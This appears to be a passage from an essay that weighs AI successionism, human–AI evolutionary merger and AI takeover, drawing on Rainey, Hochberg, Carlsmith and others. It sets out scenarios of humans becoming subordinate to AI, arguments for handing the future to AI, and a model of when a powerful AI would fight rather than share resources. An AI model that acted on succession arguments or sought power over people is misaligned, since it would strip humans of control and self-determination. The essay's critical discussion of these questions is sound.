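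The evolutionary record on Earth is also subject to selection bias. Biologists can exist only on a planet where evolution continued for long enough to produce them. If some planets once had a lineage that brought all other evolution to a halt, no biologists would be there to study it. So although evolution on Earth has survived every expansion so far, this is weaker evidence than it seems that it would survive the next.

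### Joining instead of replacing

Some of the greatest expansions in life's history began with a partnership, such as the merger of two microbes that gave rise to the cells of animals and plants. In his chapter for Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas argues that AI is part of a similar transition, in which people and machines become parts of a more capable whole. He points out that older forms of life usually survived earlier transitions. Bacteria still live alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside social ones.

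He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when engines enabled many more people to live and people came to depend on them. Such a partnership also creates new dangers. In 1924, only about half of American homes had electricity, so a weapon that destroyed electronic equipment would not have been a catastrophe. Today, he writes, it would stop water pumps, farms and transport, and mass death would soon follow.

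The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises a paper in which the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether humans and AI could become one "evolutionary individual", a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. They see early signs of this in how AI influences people's choice of partner and career, how people and AI systems train each other, and how people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In such an individual, humans might eventually provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

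Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that reliance alone would not be enough, because the combination of human and AI would itself have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Present language models don't meet this condition. They last and improve because developers retrain and update them, but they don't have offspring. They can still affect which people do well, as a change in the climate might. Even if people could have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, Rainey would treat this as borderline.

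Human–AI pairs would meet the condition if every child received an AI derived from those its parents had used, including what those systems had learned. A reliable rule of inheritance would be enough, so nobody would have to put anything into human genes. Alternatively, AI systems might reproduce by themselves and then form lasting partnerships with people, as the two ancient microbes did. Rainey expects such partners to have conflicting interests at times, and to need ways to punish cheating or choose other partners.

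Selection on families would be slow. Suppose that couples always share one kind of AI and pass it on to their children, and that couples with a new kind have 2.2 children on average while others have 2.0. The ratio of couples with the new kind to other couples would grow by 10% per generation. The new kind would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to spread from 1% of couples to half, and no kind of AI is likely to stay recognisable for that long.

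Companies could go through the process much faster. Rainey imagines a business that stores its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. The system could be copied to a new place, where it could recruit staff and create a business much like the original. Market competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that left the most descendants. Rainey thinks such businesses would probably choose, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines.

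Hochberg calls a transition of this kind "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier ones also reduced the autonomy of the parts and led to more complex and stable forms of life. But in the ancient merger, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

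The merger could therefore make evolution as a whole more open-ended while ending open-ended evolution for humans. Complex cells led to forests and whales, but a mitochondrion cannot leave its cell and live another way. If human culture became part of a larger system, that system might keep surprising any observer who could follow it, while the people inside it did what the system required.

A lineage can also play a long game as a parasite rather than a partner, as long as there is always another host. Rainey describes transmissible cancers, which start as one animal's own cells and then spread to others as independent, evolving lineages. Bach mentions the one in Tasmanian devils as an exception to his rule that cancers play short games. A similar cancer has passed from dog to dog for thousands of years.

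An exploiter can become a partner under the right conditions. In experiments with microbes, Rainey and others found that mutant cells that exploited a group could, in the right environment, become the means by which the group reproduced. He and Hochberg think the future of humans and AI will likewise depend less on the technology than on how governments and institutions shape the relationship.

### Objections to succession

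In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what he calls "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. His main example is Yudkowsky. A deep atheist does not expect evolution to lead to anything good, since it produces parasites as readily as parental love, and does not expect a machine to become kind by becoming more intelligent. Anyone who hopes that a life-like drive will lead to a good future has to trust nature or intelligence, or find another reason for that hope.

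Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to much of this outlook, also discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that the winners of a competition gain power, and that competitors can often gain a little more of it by giving up something good. If two AI lineages started out equal, but one grew by 10% a year and the other by 9% because it spent a tenth of its growth on music, the first would be more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. Carlsmith notes that the argument depends on facts nobody has established, such as how much of a disadvantage goodness is and how well very intelligent agents could agree to limit competition.

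He also objects to the extreme view, which he associates with Nick Land, that whatever wins a competition deserves support. The winner might put people in camps, or be a self-copying grey goo that eats everything. He thinks very few accelerationists apart from Land would go that far, but anyone who values strength for its own sake has to accept such outcomes.

Faggella wants the successor to be worthy, so he is not committed to this view. But even a worthy successor might not make our disappearance acceptable. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as conscious and rational beings, and that we should therefore preserve humanity. They would consider a successor only if something such as an incurable virus brought humanity to the edge of extinction.

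Successionists can reply that this favours our own species for no good reason. Samuel reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk opposed letting digital minds take over. Faggella similarly objects to tying all moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes". They are right that if a machine could feel joy or pain, it would be arbitrary to ignore this because it was made of silicon. But giving weight to its experiences doesn't mean giving none to ours. The fact that a family would enjoy a house more than its owners do doesn't entitle anyone to evict the owners.

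Another reply is that humanity will not last for ever, and that without a successor everything we value will eventually be lost. This is a reason to have successors, but not to hand over the Earth while people still live on it, because we can create successors without dying out ourselves.

It is also uncertain whether a machine could be conscious. The philosopher David Pearce told Faggella that a digital mind is a contradiction in terms, because he thinks computers cannot bind separate pieces of information into a single experience. If he is right, a civilisation of digital machines could keep making discoveries that nobody would experience. Philosophers haven't settled the question, so replacing humanity with machines could end all the consciousness we know of.

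Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks critics have defined their target too narrowly. Many people who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to replace our biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Whether that would be a loss may depend on whether everyone who wanted to stay human could.

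People could also survive but lose control of the future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently and prefers this to everyone's death. She objects that even the hopeful visions leave little room for human self-determination. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, gives an estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support such a handover, and says it is very unpopular with the public. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports it, but Williams doubts his denial.

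Under a benevolent AI ruler, people could go on writing novels and proving theorems. But societies have also kept inventing new ways to govern themselves, such as written constitutions and votes for women, and a permanent ruler would end that unless it could be persuaded to step down.

### Reasons to leave room for others

A powerful AI with a life-like drive might leave room for others because it needed them. Today's AI would stop within days if people no longer ran the power stations and repaired the hardware. But this dependence protects people only until machines can do the same work, and it protects their existence much better than their freedom. Humans depend on chickens for food and keep more than 20 billion of them alive at any time, but hardly any live as their wild ancestors did, and breeders decide how they evolve.

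Others might also be too strong to push aside. Carlsmith points out that an agent has less to gain from a struggle for power if each extra resource matters less to it than the last, or if it cares about only a limited period of time. Suppose that an AI values a share *x* of the world's resources at √*x*, and has a chance *p* of winning everything in a conflict that would otherwise leave it with nothing. Fighting is then worth *p* to it. Leaving others a share *y* in peace is worth √(1 − *y*), so it prefers peace as long as

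*y* ≤ 1 − *p*².

With an even chance of winning, the AI would leave others up to 75% rather than fight. With a 90% chance it would leave up to 19%, and with a 99% chance only about 2%. Modest appetites therefore help a lot when the two sides are roughly equal, but hardly at all when one is almost certain to win.

Partners in nature often keep each other in check without being equally strong. Soybean plants get nitrogen from bacteria in their root nodules, and they reduce the oxygen supply to nodules whose bacteria provide too little. People could similarly withhold computing power from AI systems that harmed them, but only while people controlled it. A balance of power among AI systems might not protect people. In the 1880s, for example, European governments agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without the participation of any African government.

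The remaining possibility is that the AI values what others are doing, and so makes room for them even when it could easily win. People sometimes do this. In 1995, American conservationists began returning wolves to Yellowstone National Park, about 70 years after hunters had wiped them out there. The people who released the wolves had the same drive to survive as the people who had shot them, but they cared about different things. An AI would need similar values, in addition to its drive, to make room for others.

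Those values would have to cover more than the survival of what exists now. An AI that stored every species in a zoo and every book in an archive would save much of the past, but evolution and literature would stop. To keep them open-ended, it would have to let wild animals adapt and writers write things it disliked. It would also have to step in occasionally, for example to stop one group from destroying the rest.

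Alexander would give this job to a single "Gardener" with power over the whole universe, who could prevent ruinous competition. He acknowledges that central control risks another Stalin. Carlsmith is wary of solving the problem with so much power, and points to older protections such as individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances. These guard against mistakes by whoever holds power, and an AI that loved forests and poetry could make mistakes just as a selfish one could.

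In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Carlsmith therefore answers Faggella's question by saying he hopes the successor will be a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI tools helping people to think more clearly and find out what is really good. Such a civilisation might eventually decide to create minds very different from ours and share the world with them. It could also decide not to, or try it on a small scale and then change its mind, which it could no longer do once an AI successor had taken over.
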